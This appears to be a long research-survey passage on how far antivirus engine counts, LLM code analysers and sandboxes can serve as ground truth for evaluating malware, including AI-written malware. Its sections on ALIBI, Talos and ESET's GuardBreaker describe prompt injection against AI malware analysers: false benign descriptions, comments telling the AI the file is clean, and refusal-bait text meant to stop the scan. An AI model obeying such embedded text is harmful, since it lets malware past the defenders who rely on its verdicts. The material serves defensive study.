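| Test set | Files | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, first obfuscation tool | 60 | 25.4% |
| Ransomware, second obfuscation tool | 60 | 29.2% |
| Obfuscated harmless programs | 80 | 23.4% |
| Ordinary harmless programs | 156 | 0% |

The engines on VirusTotal were generally more aggressive than the vendors' desktop products. On VirusTotal, recall was higher for 25 of the 36 vendors and precision was lower for 26. ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360 detected most of the first ransomware set on VirusTotal, but their desktop products detected none of it.

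Some desktop products may do their analysis on the vendor's servers, so the researchers repeated the test with an internet connection. The results changed for 13 products. Nine of these caught more malware and seven became less precise. These changes brought their results closer to those of the VirusTotal versions, but differences remained.

VirusTotal warns that its engines may be stricter or less capable than the commercial products. For these files, the extra strictness had the larger effect. A program that no engine on VirusTotal flags would therefore probably pass a desktop scan too, but one with many detections might still get past the product on a victim's computer. The researchers only scanned the files, however, and many desktop products also watch programs as they run. A product that missed the ransomware in a scan might have stopped it once it began to encrypt files.

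All the disagreements involved obfuscated files, so the two versions may agree more often on unobfuscated malware. Which version detects more may also depend on what the engines scan. An earlier study that Zhu's group cites found that the VirusTotal versions of vendors' scanners caught fewer phishing websites than the stand-alone versions did.

### Android apps altered one part at a time

An obfuscated file differs from the original in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected an engine's verdict. To separate these effects, Meng and colleagues changed one kind of content at a time in 23,184 Android apps and compared the verdicts before and after, using about 971,000 reports in all. The apps included malware, apps with intrusive advertising, apps approved by a Chinese industry body, and apps from ordinary stores.

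One change removed the app's digital signature, a developer's cryptographic seal unrelated to the signatures engines use to recognise malware. At the first scan, 31.4% of the malicious verdicts changed to "undetected", and the average detection count fell by 28.2%.

Android does not normally install an app without a valid signature, so the unsigned apps posed no threat, although the counts alone would make them look stealthier. "Undetected" could even be the better verdict for them. One engine, Zoner, seems to have stopped flagging most of them because they would not install. It dropped 90% of its detections when the apps had no signature, but only about a quarter when the researchers signed them again with a new key.

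Most engines probably lost detections simply because the altered files had new hashes. Apps with a new signature install normally and contain the same code as before, yet they too lost 24% to 25% of their malicious verdicts at the first scan. Each engine's average loss across the three versions ranged from 0.2% to 79%. When VirusTotal analysed the unsigned apps again, the share of lost verdicts fell from 31.4% to 15.4%, so about half of the lost verdicts had returned without any change to the files.

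The researchers also did the opposite, removing what the apps could do while keeping much of their appearance. They emptied the functions in each app's Java and Kotlin code, where most Android malware keeps its harmful instructions, but left the function names in place.

| Change to the app | Can it still do harm? | Fall in average detection count |
|---|---|---|
| New digital signature | Yes | 19% |
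| No digital signature | No, it will not normally install | 28% |
| Main code emptied | Rarely | 54% |

The engines clearly rely on code, since emptying it had the largest effect, but nearly half of the detections remained. Among the malware alone, detections fell by 58%, so about two in five remained on apps whose main code could no longer do anything. One app with 29 detections still had six after the researchers emptied all its code. Some of the remaining detections may be justified, because a few apps also keep malicious instructions in other components. Others must have come from names, images, settings or whatever else was left.

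Changing a signature could also make harmless apps look malicious. When Meng and colleagues re-signed apps with a publicly known key, 90% of the new detections carried the name "Android.PUA.DebugKey", which refers to the key and not to anything the app does. They report in one passage that 20% of roughly 7,100 previously undetected apps drew at least one detection after their signatures were changed, but in another they put the share at 94%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though either would be a serious problem for a study with a threshold of one detection.

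Packing had opposite effects on different engines. A packed app carries its main code in encrypted form and decrypts it when it starts. Legitimate developers also use packing to protect their apps. K7GW, ESET-NOD32 and Ikarus flagged at least 96% of the packed apps whose originals they had not flagged. Ten other engines lost about 90% or more of their earlier detections, although for some of them, re-signing the apps without packing them had already removed most of these. A packed app could therefore have about as many detections as the original, but from largely different engines. Many of the detections named only the packing, so they did not show that an engine had recognised the program inside.

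### Code that arrives later

An engine cannot find malicious code in a file that does not yet contain it. To study such cases, Meng and colleagues used 2,000 known malware samples and made small apps that downloaded the malware only after someone launched them. They followed VirusTotal's verdicts for seven days. Only one engine, Ikarus, detected the apps, starting on the first day.

The companies behind the other engines had opportunities to find out what the apps did. Computers from 49 apparently separate organisations requested the malware from the researchers' server during the week, most of them within a day. Two antivirus companies ran sandboxes for VirusTotal, but their engines' verdicts on the apps did not change.

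Ikarus may have run the apps, but the evidence is thin. Meng's group concludes that it must have, because the apps were new to it. In the one example they describe, Ikarus gave the app a generic name, "Trojan.AndroidOS.Agent", although it had a different, more specific name for the downloaded malware. A static rule against apps that fetch and load outside code could have produced the same result.

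It is also debatable whether the other engines were wrong. The submitted file contained no malware, and ordinary apps also download code, for instance to install urgent fixes. An evaluator who scans only the first file of a multi-stage attack is testing the least harmful part. If a language model writes such an attack, we should expect few or no detections of the first file, regardless of the model's skill.

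### Language models that read code

A language model can go beyond matching patterns and describe what a piece of code appears to do. In April 2023, VirusTotal introduced Code Insight, which uses a language model to write plain-language summaries of code for security analysts (VirusTotal, 2023). It has since extended the tool to many more file types.

On one day in October 2025, VirusTotal ran Code Insight on 9,981 Apple programs it had first received that day. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) report in *Reversing at Scale* that the system analyzed only the programs, without earlier detections or other background. It found several pieces of malware that no engine had flagged, including one that stole information from Macs. It also helped identify 30 false positives from the engines, which the vendors' products no longer produce.

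Code Insight can therefore catch some of the engines' false positives and false negatives. But calculating its own sensitivity and specificity would require knowing whether each of the 9,981 programs was actually malicious.

The difference between engines and language models is clearest for files that contain almost no code. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. People extend it with skills, which are small packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no engine flagged. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source before using the skill. Code Insight, which then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to examine skills, identified this as a way to deliver malware.

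The engines may not have been at fault, because the package they received was mostly harmless text. When VirusTotal scanned the Mac program at the end of the chain, 16 engines flagged it. The same attack therefore had a detection count of 0 or 16, depending on the file submitted. The undetected agent tools in *MalTool* may be similar.

VirusTotal now also shows verdicts from other companies' AI systems. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced one such system, which examines extensions for a popular code editor and rates each as benign, suspicious or malicious. A researcher who reports "VirusTotal's verdict" in 2026 should say whether it came from the antivirus engines or from a language model, because the two can disagree completely, as they did about the Yahoo Finance skill.

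### A false account inside the file

Language models depend on appearance in a new way, because they read any text in a file that describes the program, and the program's author controls that text. In *ALIBI*, Choi and colleagues added a false, innocent description to malicious programs, in a part of the file that the computer never executes. The change was designed to leave the programs' behavior unchanged, but the researchers did not run the altered files to confirm this.

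They then gave information extracted from each file to three language models and asked for a verdict. Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated 35 of 50 Windows programs malicious, and the researchers used those 35 for all three models. They also tested 40 malicious Linux programs. After the change, the verdicts were:

| Model | Windows: rated benign | Windows: rated anything but malicious | Linux: rated benign |
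|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 |

Gemini, the oldest of the three, accepted the false account in most cases. Instruction-following alone does not explain this, because text that directly told Gemini to change its verdict had no effect on any of the 35 programs. GPT and Claude never called a program benign, but they often rated one "suspicious" instead of "malicious", which could lower its priority for an analyst. When they kept the "malicious" verdict, their stated confidence still fell slightly.

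The 25 and 15 in the table probably overstate the effect on GPT and Claude. Gemini's original verdicts determined which programs were included, so either model may have rated some of them only suspicious from the start. The study lists nine programs that GPT rated suspicious both before and after the change.

Choi and colleagues also tried warning Gemini not to trust information in a file about the file's purpose. In a repeat of the experiment, 29 of the 35 malware programs passed as benign without the warning, and 15 (43%) still did with it. The test included no harmless programs, so it can't show how many of those the warning would have caused Gemini to flag.

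The same alteration also changed the verdicts of ordinary antivirus software, even though the added content never runs. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs but missed ten of those 39 after the change. Defender does not weigh written explanations, so the added content probably disturbed the patterns it looks for.

These figures come from an analyser that Choi's group built, not from Code Insight, and VirusTotal may use different models, instructions and safeguards. The results show that two language models can differ greatly on the same altered files, so a study that uses an AI verdict needs to name the model and version that produced it.

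### Text aimed at AI analysers in real attacks

Less than three weeks after launching Code Insight, VirusTotal (2023) reported that it had found no malware from real attacks that was designed to confuse the tool, only demonstrations by people testing it. VirusTotal did not plan to filter out such files, because its purpose is to scan everything and share what it finds.

Attackers have since adopted the idea. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families that contain text meant for AI analysers. Cisco's Talos research group collected them between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a script with a comment telling AI tools that it was harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four authors.

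Imitation does not prove that the comment worked. In Talos's tests, the best technique influenced the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This is far below the 86% that *ALIBI* achieved against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the tests used different text and analysers. Fetterman notes that such text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it. An analyser that treats the text as evidence could be more likely to flag the file.

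Other attackers have tried to stop the analysis altogether. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, from the antivirus company ESET, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. The script contained the kind of request that AI models are trained to refuse, apparently to make a scanner stop before it reached the malicious code. WeLiveSecurity also mentions software packages that included instructions for the model to report them as clean, or so much text that the model might never reach the harmful part.

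An evaluator should report the number of refusals and incomplete readings separately from benign verdicts. Neither a refusal nor an antivirus engine's time-out means that the program was judged benign, so recording them as "not flagged" would make the program look stealthier than it is.

Evaluators of AI systems could face the same problem even without an attacker. Language models usually comment the code they write, and a model asked for attack code may add a note that the program is only a simulation or a teaching example. If another language model grades the code, that note may affect the grade. Grading each program with and without its comments would measure the effect.

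### Three scanners and 67,453 agent skills

Detectors that respond to different parts of a file can disagree even when each works as intended. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, runs three kinds of scanner on every skill, which allows a large test of this. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results for 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each as of 31 May 2026. The team came from the foundation behind OpenClaw and from NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

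| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files in the package, using antivirus engines, and the reputation of web addresses | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

Here a skill counts as flagged if the scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners. At least one scanner flagged 35,600, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one.

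The 81.9% depends heavily on SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of all the skills and produced 91% of the flags that no other scanner matched. By contrast, at least one other scanner also flagged 65% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged.

The share of skills that all three scanners flagged, 0.69%, could not have exceeded 6.6%, because static analysis flagged only 6.6% of skills. If the scanners had flagged skills independently at their actual rates, all three would have flagged about 167 skills by chance (0.077 × 0.066 × 0.487 × 67,453). The real total was nearly three times that. Still, the scanners agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, Koc and colleagues put the three pairs between 0.045 and 0.082.

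This is roughly what one would expect given what they inspect. In the published data, only about 20% of the skills include any file besides the main instructions, and only 10% include code. For the rest, the antivirus engines had little to scan except a text document. SkillSpector instead warns about abilities that could cause damage if misused. It gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files, because the skill uses the person's existing login. The registry listed the skill as clean, and both assessments can be right.

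Engines can also react to the subject of a skill. On ClawHub's *Skill Scan* page, 8 of 64 engines flag a skill that checks other skills for threats, although the registry's review calls it reasonable to use as a security aid. The page gives no reason for the detections. The skill may come with test files that imitate attacks, and an engine that matches patterns may not distinguish these from real attacks. A researcher using a threshold of 8 engines would label this defensive tool as malware.

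### Why the registry's verdict is not ground truth

ClawHub combines the scanners' results into a final verdict on each skill, and a researcher might be tempted to use this as the correct answer. It seems to reveal which scanner is best at what:

| Final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4% | 3% | 33% | 63% |
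| Suspicious | 25,504 | 13% | 12% | 75% | 21% |
| Malicious | 206 | 73% | 13% | 7% | 24% |

In this table, VirusTotal appears to be good at finding malicious skills, and SkillSpector appears to miss almost all of them. The scanners are scored against final verdicts, 99.6% of which came from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that was given the scanners' results. If the model tends to label a skill malicious whenever VirusTotal reports malware, VirusTotal will score well even when it is wrong.

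SkillSpector raises a further difficulty because it also relies partly on a language model. When it and GPT-5.5 agree that a skill is suspicious, they may have recognised the same danger or made the same mistake. Koc and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call the verdicts a "silver" standard, meaning useful automatic labels that no person has checked, and ask other researchers not to present them as ground truth. They also warn that another model could use a different threshold for calling a skill suspicious.

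In this dataset, "malicious" does not always mean malware. None of the three scanners had flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills, and the model based its verdict on other information, such as the skill's origin. One skill was labelled malicious because it openly offered to bypass websites' bot defences. A registry may reasonably ban such a tool, but an antivirus engine is not wrong to report no malware in it.

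Xiong and Zhang carried out the human check that this dataset lacks, using the same registry. Two people with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review. From their answers, the study estimated how well three scanners performed on a pool of 276 skills:

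| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 51% |

The language model found the most skills that deserved review, but it missed about four in ten of them and wrongly flagged about one in five of the rest. Static analysis raised few false alarms but found few of the skills that deserved review. Combining the scanners would still have missed some, because an estimated 24% of the skills that none of them flagged also deserved review.

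VirusTotal did poorly partly because the reviewers were looking for any serious concern, including threats to privacy or money, while antivirus engines scan mainly for malware. The rates also may not hold for the rest of the registry, because the pool contained only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March 2026. These were less than half a percent of the skills that all three scanners had covered.

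Even with these limits, the 180 human judgements show how often each scanner is wrong, which the 67,453 automatic verdicts cannot. An evaluator who has a language model grade AI-written attack code similarly needs people to review a sample of that code without seeing the model's verdicts. The reviewers should judge the property the evaluation is supposed to measure, whether that is malice, functionality or stealth.

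## What do sandboxes miss or distort?

A sandbox runs a program automatically instead of judging it by how it looks, but it records only what the program does on one machine in a few minutes. A program that does nothing there may be harmless, broken or waiting for something the machine lacks.

### From launch to verdict

A run begins with a machine image, which is a saved copy of an operating system with its settings, software and user files. The sandbox usually starts this image as a virtual machine, copies the file onto it and launches the file. A script may also move the mouse or click buttons. Monitoring software inside or outside the virtual machine records events such as new processes, changed files and network connections. When the program ends or the time limit expires, the sandbox saves the record and restores the clean image for the next file.

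Rules then turn the recorded events into a verdict. Some sandboxes add up points for suspicious events, while other rules look for one telling combination. For example, on a normal Windows machine, only wininit.exe starts the system program services.exe, so a rule described in VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) matches any file whose run produces a services.exe with a different parent. A program that triggers no rule gets no malicious verdict, whether it ran harmlessly or never started properly.

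VirusTotal displays sandbox verdicts beside the engines' verdicts, and the two can differ sharply. In October 2026, VirusTotal described a program that steals passwords from Macs. VirusTotal's sandbox rated the program malicious, but only 6 of 76 engines flagged it.

Vendors also run files in their own sandboxes, which can affect their engines' later verdicts. For *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) sent VirusTotal and several other services a harmless program that contacted the researchers' server at regular intervals. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. Most runs happened well after VirusTotal had displayed its results, so the first verdicts on a new file may not reflect any vendor's sandbox.

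### Missing software, servers and users

Researchers often leave out details that readers need to judge a sandbox result. In *SoK* (2024), Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 papers that used sandboxes and found that fewer than 40% documented settings such as the installed software, the time limit and the number of runs.

To measure how much the settings matter, they ran 1,471 recent malware samples from eight families in two sandboxes, for up to two minutes each. They equipped one with 18 extra programs, 280 fake documents, saved passwords and simulated mouse and keyboard activity. They left the other close to its default settings. From source code and manual analysis, they knew what traces each family should leave:

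| Family | Expected trace | Configured sandbox | Default sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTesla | File activity | 74.5% of samples | 0.5% |
| AgentTesla | Contact with a malicious server | 47.5% | 0% |
| Lokibot | Marker that prevents a second copy from running | 94.7% | 10.7% |
| Ponystealer | Changes to the Windows registry | 76.5% | 71% |

On average, the configured sandbox recorded the expected file activity 1.6 times as often as the default one, and the expected network activity 4.5 times as often. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because the configured sandbox was VMRay, a commercial service that monitors programs from outside the virtual machine, while the default one was Cuckoo, which is free. Running both configurations on one product would have separated the effect of the settings from the effect of the product.

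Even the configured sandbox missed a lot. In one family, Blacknet, 72% of the samples crashed because of missing components or incompatibility with Windows 10. The failure rate for malware in general may be higher, because malware that had stayed inactive in every earlier run would have had little chance of being selected for the study. The researchers required four kinds of indicator to agree on each sample's family, and two of these normally rely on recorded behaviour or network traffic.

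Some malware acts only when it finds a particular target. Küchler and colleagues found that Blackmoon, which attacks banking customers by inserting code into other programs, exited when none of its target programs was running. Other malware needs instructions from a server that may have gone offline before the sandbox runs the sample.

A program may also wait for user input. Küchler's group found that at least 20% of the malicious programs still running after 15 minutes used a graphical interface to communicate with the user. A script that clicks at random may close a simple message, but it is unlikely to complete an installer or enter the right password.

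### How long is long enough?

Küchler and colleagues also measured what a longer run adds by running about 100,000 Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each. About 86,000 were new files with at least five detections on VirusTotal, which the researchers treated as malicious. They recorded which basic blocks (short sequences of instructions that always run together) each program executed. Of the blocks that ran within 15 minutes, 98% had run within the first two minutes.

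Later researchers have relied on this result. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites it to justify its own time limit, and each run in *MLRan* (2025), a dataset of ransomware behaviour, also stops after two minutes.

But the 98% is a share of the code that ran, and on average the programs ran only about 22% of their code. For a program with 10,000 blocks, these averages would mean that about 2,117 blocks had run after two minutes and 2,160 after fifteen, leaving 7,840 unseen. Much of the unseen code presumably needs a different trigger, such as a command from a server. Some of it may never matter, since the harmless programs also ran only 24% of their code.

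Two minutes can still be too short to study network activity. In earlier work cited by Küchler's group, Rossow and colleagues ran malware for up to an hour and found that only 23.6% of the addresses it contacted appeared in the first five minutes.

Deliberate delays were a smaller problem than commonly believed. About 14% of the malicious programs paused themselves at least once, but only 3.1% paused for more than three minutes in total. Sandboxes can skip such pauses, but only 4 of the 32 that ran the harmless test program did.

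Monitoring slows a program down, so less of it runs within the time limit. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, a five-minute run was equivalent to about two minutes and twenty seconds of normal running. Two studies with the same five-minute limit may therefore have observed quite different amounts of behaviour.

### Programs that recognise the test machine

Some malware checks for signs of a test machine, such as very little memory, and exits if it finds them. Alrawi and colleagues found that 70.5% of samples from the Formbook family failed to run for this kind of reason, even in the configured sandbox.

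Estimates of how common sandbox evasion is depend on what researchers count. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites measurements that 40% to 80% of modern malware uses at least one evasive technique. Fewer samples will hide their behaviour, because a good sandbox can pass many of their checks. Küchler's group cites a 2014 measurement by the security company Symantec, in which 18% of samples would not run in a virtual machine.

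In Küchler's experiment, about 10% of the malicious programs did too little to count as having run. So did about 10% of the harmless ones, which seldom have a reason to hide their behaviour. Missing components, missing arguments and damaged files may therefore explain much of the inactivity, and an almost empty report does not show that the program recognised the sandbox.

In *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) took 334 malware samples that had stopped early in a sandbox and used language models to find the checks responsible and make the sandbox skip them. They report success with 79% of the samples, meaning that the program ran past the point where it had stopped. Some of these samples may still not have reached their harmful code. The samples also came from a group that already looked evasive, so the 79%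 is not an estimate of how common evasion is.

One sample of the information stealer StealC exits if it is run after a built-in expiry date in 2023. That check would stop the program on a victim's computer too. A sandbox run today would correctly find this copy inactive, but a researcher could not conclude that it was harmless when it was new.

### Activity that belongs to something else

Sandboxes can also record too much. An operating system starts processes, writes files and contacts servers on its own, and a sandbox may attribute some of this activity to the file under test. Alrawi's group recorded 6,610 domains and network addresses, then removed about 20% by hand as benign. The malware itself may have contacted some of those, for instance to check that it had a connection, but listing them as malicious would still have been wrong.

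VirusTotal had a similar problem with its rule about services.exe. The first draft also covered lsass.exe, a normal Windows process that handles logins, and matched 19 of 43 clean programs. In the reports for those 19, the sandbox had recorded an unexpected parent process for lsass.exe. VirusTotal removed lsass.exe from the rule.

Sandboxes can also describe the same event differently. When one malicious program used the Windows task scheduler to launch another file, the CAPE sandbox recorded the scheduler as the file's parent, while the Zenbox sandbox recorded no parent. A rule that depends on that parent would match only the CAPE report.

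Sandboxes miss what malware does through processes they are not following. About 2% of the samples in Küchler's experiment injected code into such processes, so part of their activity was missing from the results.

These errors affect the AI studies that use sandboxes to check whether generated malware works. *MalGEN* matched its programs' recorded behaviour to categories of attack, but some of that behaviour may have come from what any packaged program does when it starts. Running a harmless program packaged in the same way would show how much of it did. *LLMalMorph* compared the system functions that original and rewritten malware called. If the original stopped early in the sandbox, a rewrite could pass by stopping at the same point, even if the model had broken all the code after that point.

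### Why AI-written programs may appear inert

A program that a model has just written may never have run anywhere, whereas malware collected from real attacks has often worked on somebody's computer. The new program may need a library that the sandbox image lacks, a file name on the command line, a server that nobody has set up, or access to a language model. A general-purpose sandbox that receives only the file cannot supply these.

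Consider a harmless example. A model writes a Python script that reads a spreadsheet of temperatures, asks an online language model to describe the trend and saves the description as a text file. The evaluator runs the same script four times, adding one missing requirement each time:

| The evaluator provides | What the script does | Text file saved? |
|---|---|---|
| The script alone | Stops because a spreadsheet library is missing | No |
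| The library as well | Asks for the name of a spreadsheet and stops | No |
| A spreadsheet and its name as well | Reads the spreadsheet, then stops because it has no access key for the model | No |
| A key and a network connection as well | Finishes the job | Yes |

None of the first three runs reaches the step where the script saves its output. If that step encrypted the user's documents instead, their reports would look much the same. "No malicious behaviour" would accurately describe each of those runs even though the program was malicious.

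Requiring a minimum level of activity does not reliably identify these failures. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* counts a sample as having run if it calls at least 50 Windows functions. Python opens many files before it runs the first line of a script, so the temperature script could pass that test and still stop at the missing library.

The problem can also distort comparisons between AI models. Suppose two models write equally effective programs, but only one uses outside libraries. Many of that model's programs will stop immediately in a sandbox without those libraries. An evaluator testing whether the code works will then underrate the model, while one who treats a lack of alerts as stealth will overrate it.

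Programs that call a language model while running are harder still to test. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) mentions HONESTCUE, which Google discovered. This malware requests code from Google's Gemini model and then runs it. If the sandbox blocks the connection, or the access key has expired, the harmful code never exists on the test machine. Engines face a similar difficulty with the Android apps that Meng and colleagues built to download malware after launch. Even a successful run may be unrepresentative when a program calls a language model, because the model can write different code the next time.

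### Are newer sandboxes more realistic?

Sandbox developers can reply that many of these measurements describe old products, and some newer evidence supports them. Sui and colleagues compared seven current sandboxes with three computers equipped for AI work and found that traditional checks for virtual machines did not reliably distinguish the two groups. But twelve traces of AI software, including a model access key and a locally running model service, appeared on the three computers and on none of the sandboxes. The study did not show that malware already exploits this difference, and malware that did so would also skip the many real computers without AI tools. The more immediate consequence for an evaluator is that a program that relies on finding a key or a local model on the machine would have failed in all seven sandboxes.

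Sandboxes can partly make up for a missing server. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (2025) presents a sandbox for malware on embedded devices that can replay a server's responses when the malware requests them, which helps when the real server has disappeared. A program that a model has just written may have no earlier responses to replay, so someone would have to build the server.

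A sandbox can also miss behaviour because its hardware is outdated. VirusTotal's older macOS sandbox, Box of Apples, dates from 2015 and ran on Intel processors, which Apple has since replaced with its own chips. According to VirusTotal's announcement in October 2026, modern programs either failed on the old hardware or skipped some of their code. Research that uses VirusTotal's macOS behaviour data, such as the malware study by Lastanao Miró et al. (2025), may have the same gaps. VirusTotal's new sandbox, macOS Mirage, runs macOS 26 on Apple's chips, and VirusTotal says it captures process and file activity without losing events.

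This is a vendor's account of its own product, illustrated with selected malware. It gives good reason to think Mirage can run programs that Box of Apples could not, but it does not show how often Mirage's verdicts are right.

A sandbox can miss malicious behavior when it runs a program without the files that program needs. VirusTotal's main example, the password stealer that only six engines flagged, downloaded a second malicious program that depended on hidden files the first had created. When VirusTotal ran the second program alone, it exited in under a second. Yet 28 of 76 engines flagged it, so the engines gave a better indication that it was malicious than the isolated run did.

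VirusTotal also acknowledges that some Mac malware needs a person to click through an installer or enter a password. Analysts can operate Mirage by hand for up to 30 minutes and choose between a real and a simulated internet connection. This option is only available through Private Scanning, the paid service that returns no antivirus verdicts. The analyst still has to know what the program needs, which for AI-written code may mean building a test environment around the task the model was given.

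## Can statistics and careful reporting repair the verdicts?

Researchers can get better labels from the same verdicts by ignoring weak engines, merging related ones, giving reliable ones more weight or estimating every engine's errors. Each repair assumes that the engines will make similar errors on new files and on the files researchers used to design the repair. Code from a new AI model can easily break that assumption.

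### Trusting a few engines

Zhu and colleagues tested nine engines that earlier papers had favoured: AVG, ESET-NOD32, F-Secure, Ikarus, Kaspersky, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec. On the ransomware and the ordinary harmless programs, the nine worked well at a threshold of 1 or 2, but requiring all nine to agree missed half of the ransomware. Most of the engines had fairly stable verdicts, but F-Secure did not, and its accuracy was also subpar.

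A fixed list also assumes that engines that were accurate on one set of files will be accurate on the next. *Maat* tested this by finding which engines labelled at least 90% of apps correctly in each of several datasets. Eleven engines reached 90% on 100 older hand-labelled apps, and 37 did on 100 apps from 2019. Only five reached it on every dataset: ESET-NOD32, Fortinet, Ikarus, McAfee and Symantec's mobile engine.

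The figure of 37 is weak evidence that these engines detect malware well, because 90 of the 100 apps from 2019 were benign. An engine that flagged nothing would have scored 90% and qualified. Bitdefender was among the 37, but in a separate check its engine on VirusTotal detected none of ten malicious apps sampled from an older collection. Choosing engines by their record therefore requires checking sensitivity and specificity separately.

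A trusted engine can also drop out of the reports. F-Secure's share of correct labels fell from above 90% on 7 June 2019 to about 70% two weeks later, and was back at 90% by 15 July. *Maat* attributes the swings partly to F-Secure changing its verdicts and partly to VirusTotal leaving F-Secure out of some reports.

### Merging engines that vote together

Zhu and colleagues recommend treating closely matched engines as redundant votes and reducing their weight. If each of the five groups of engines they found counted as one vote, the 65 engines would supply 54 votes. A file flagged by all six engines in the largest group and by two unrelated engines would have three votes instead of eight.

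ClarAVy, the tool that Joyce and colleagues built to name malware families, already does something similar. It groups products by known links between vendors, such as ownership and licensing, and counts related products as one vote when they return the same word for a file. By default, it uses a word to describe a file's behaviour only if at least five unrelated products support it.

Grouping engines by known links can produce different groups from grouping them by statistical similarity. Public records omit connections that vendors have not disclosed. Grouping by similarity would merge Microsoft with McAfee and Cyren, but these engines may agree because they were right about the same files, and merging accurate engines discards good evidence. The groups also go out of date. Joyce and colleagues found that relationships between engines changed quickly and concluded that each engine's weight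 should vary with time.

Merging engines removes near-copies, but the remaining groups may still share training data or sources of malware. A researcher who merges engines also has to choose the threshold again, because four votes from separate groups are harder to get than four detections from any engines.

### Learning how much a detection is worth

A detection should count for more when the engine rarely flags harmless files. Suppose engine A flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones. A detection from engine A multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01). If engine B flags 90% of malicious files and 60% of harmless ones, its detection multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

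These multipliers can be combined if the engines' errors are independent. If a second product runs A's engine under licence, a method that assumes independence will multiply the odds by 90 twice, or by 8,100 in total, although the second detection adds no evidence.

In *Better Malware Ground Truth*, Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015) used VirusTotal's verdicts on 279,327 programs to learn how much weight to give each engine. Their first method, expectation maximization, needs no verified files. It starts with a guess about which files are malicious, estimates each engine's error rates from that guess, then uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. This method was consistently more accurate than any unweighted threshold.

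Their second method learns the weights from files already known to be malicious or harmless. With as few as 100 such files, chosen at random, it detected 80% of malware while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless files. The best threshold detected 60% at the same false-positive rate.

Both results depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. Kantchelian and colleagues used what they call "future-derived ground truth". Zhu's group objects that Kantchelian's team had no real ground truth for the malware and assumed that labels were stable after four weeks. If later verdicts supplied the answers, malware that the engines never learned to detect would not have counted as a miss. In that case, the experiment is good evidence that weights help predict the engines' eventual verdicts, but weaker evidence that weights help identify which files are malicious.

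*Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2018) finds that the first method also assumes that about half of the files are malicious and that the engines raise few false alarms. In simulations where every engine had error rates of 40% to 50%, the method's estimate of the malicious share was sometimes wrong by about 80 percentage points. With error rates of 10% to 20%, the estimate was accurate to within one point. Few useful engines flag 40% of harmless files, so in practice the assumption of independence is probably the greater weakness.

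An AI evaluation may need only 100 verified files, but they have to be a random sample of the programs that the evaluator wants to label. Weights learned from malware from 2012 to 2014 may not suit new code written by a model.

### *Maat*'s learned labels

*Maat* replaces the threshold with a classifier trained on the scan reports of 24,553 malicious and 24,162 benign Android apps. In the simpler of its two versions, each engine contributes 1 if it flagged the app, 0 if it did not and −1 if it is missing from the report. The other version selects 16 engines that were correct on at least 90% of the apps and kept the same verdict on an app at least 90% of the time. It adds details such as the age of the report, the detection count and the permissions the app requests, for a total of 372 features.

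*Maat* uses these numbers to build a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether ESET-NOD32 flagged the app, and the forest combines the trees' results into one label.

The paper tested the forests on the two sets of 100 hand-labelled apps. With a few exceptions, the simpler version matched the best threshold for each scan date in 2019, even when its training reports came from 2018. This is useful because a researcher in 2019 could not have known the best threshold in advance. A malware detector trained on *Maat*'s labels also scored higher on average than one trained on labels from the best threshold.

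The version with more features usually did much worse on the 2019 apps. One of its trees labelled new malware correctly only because an engine called Babable was missing from the reports. A missing engine isn't evidence that an app is malicious, so the tree could fail as soon as VirusTotal restored Babable.

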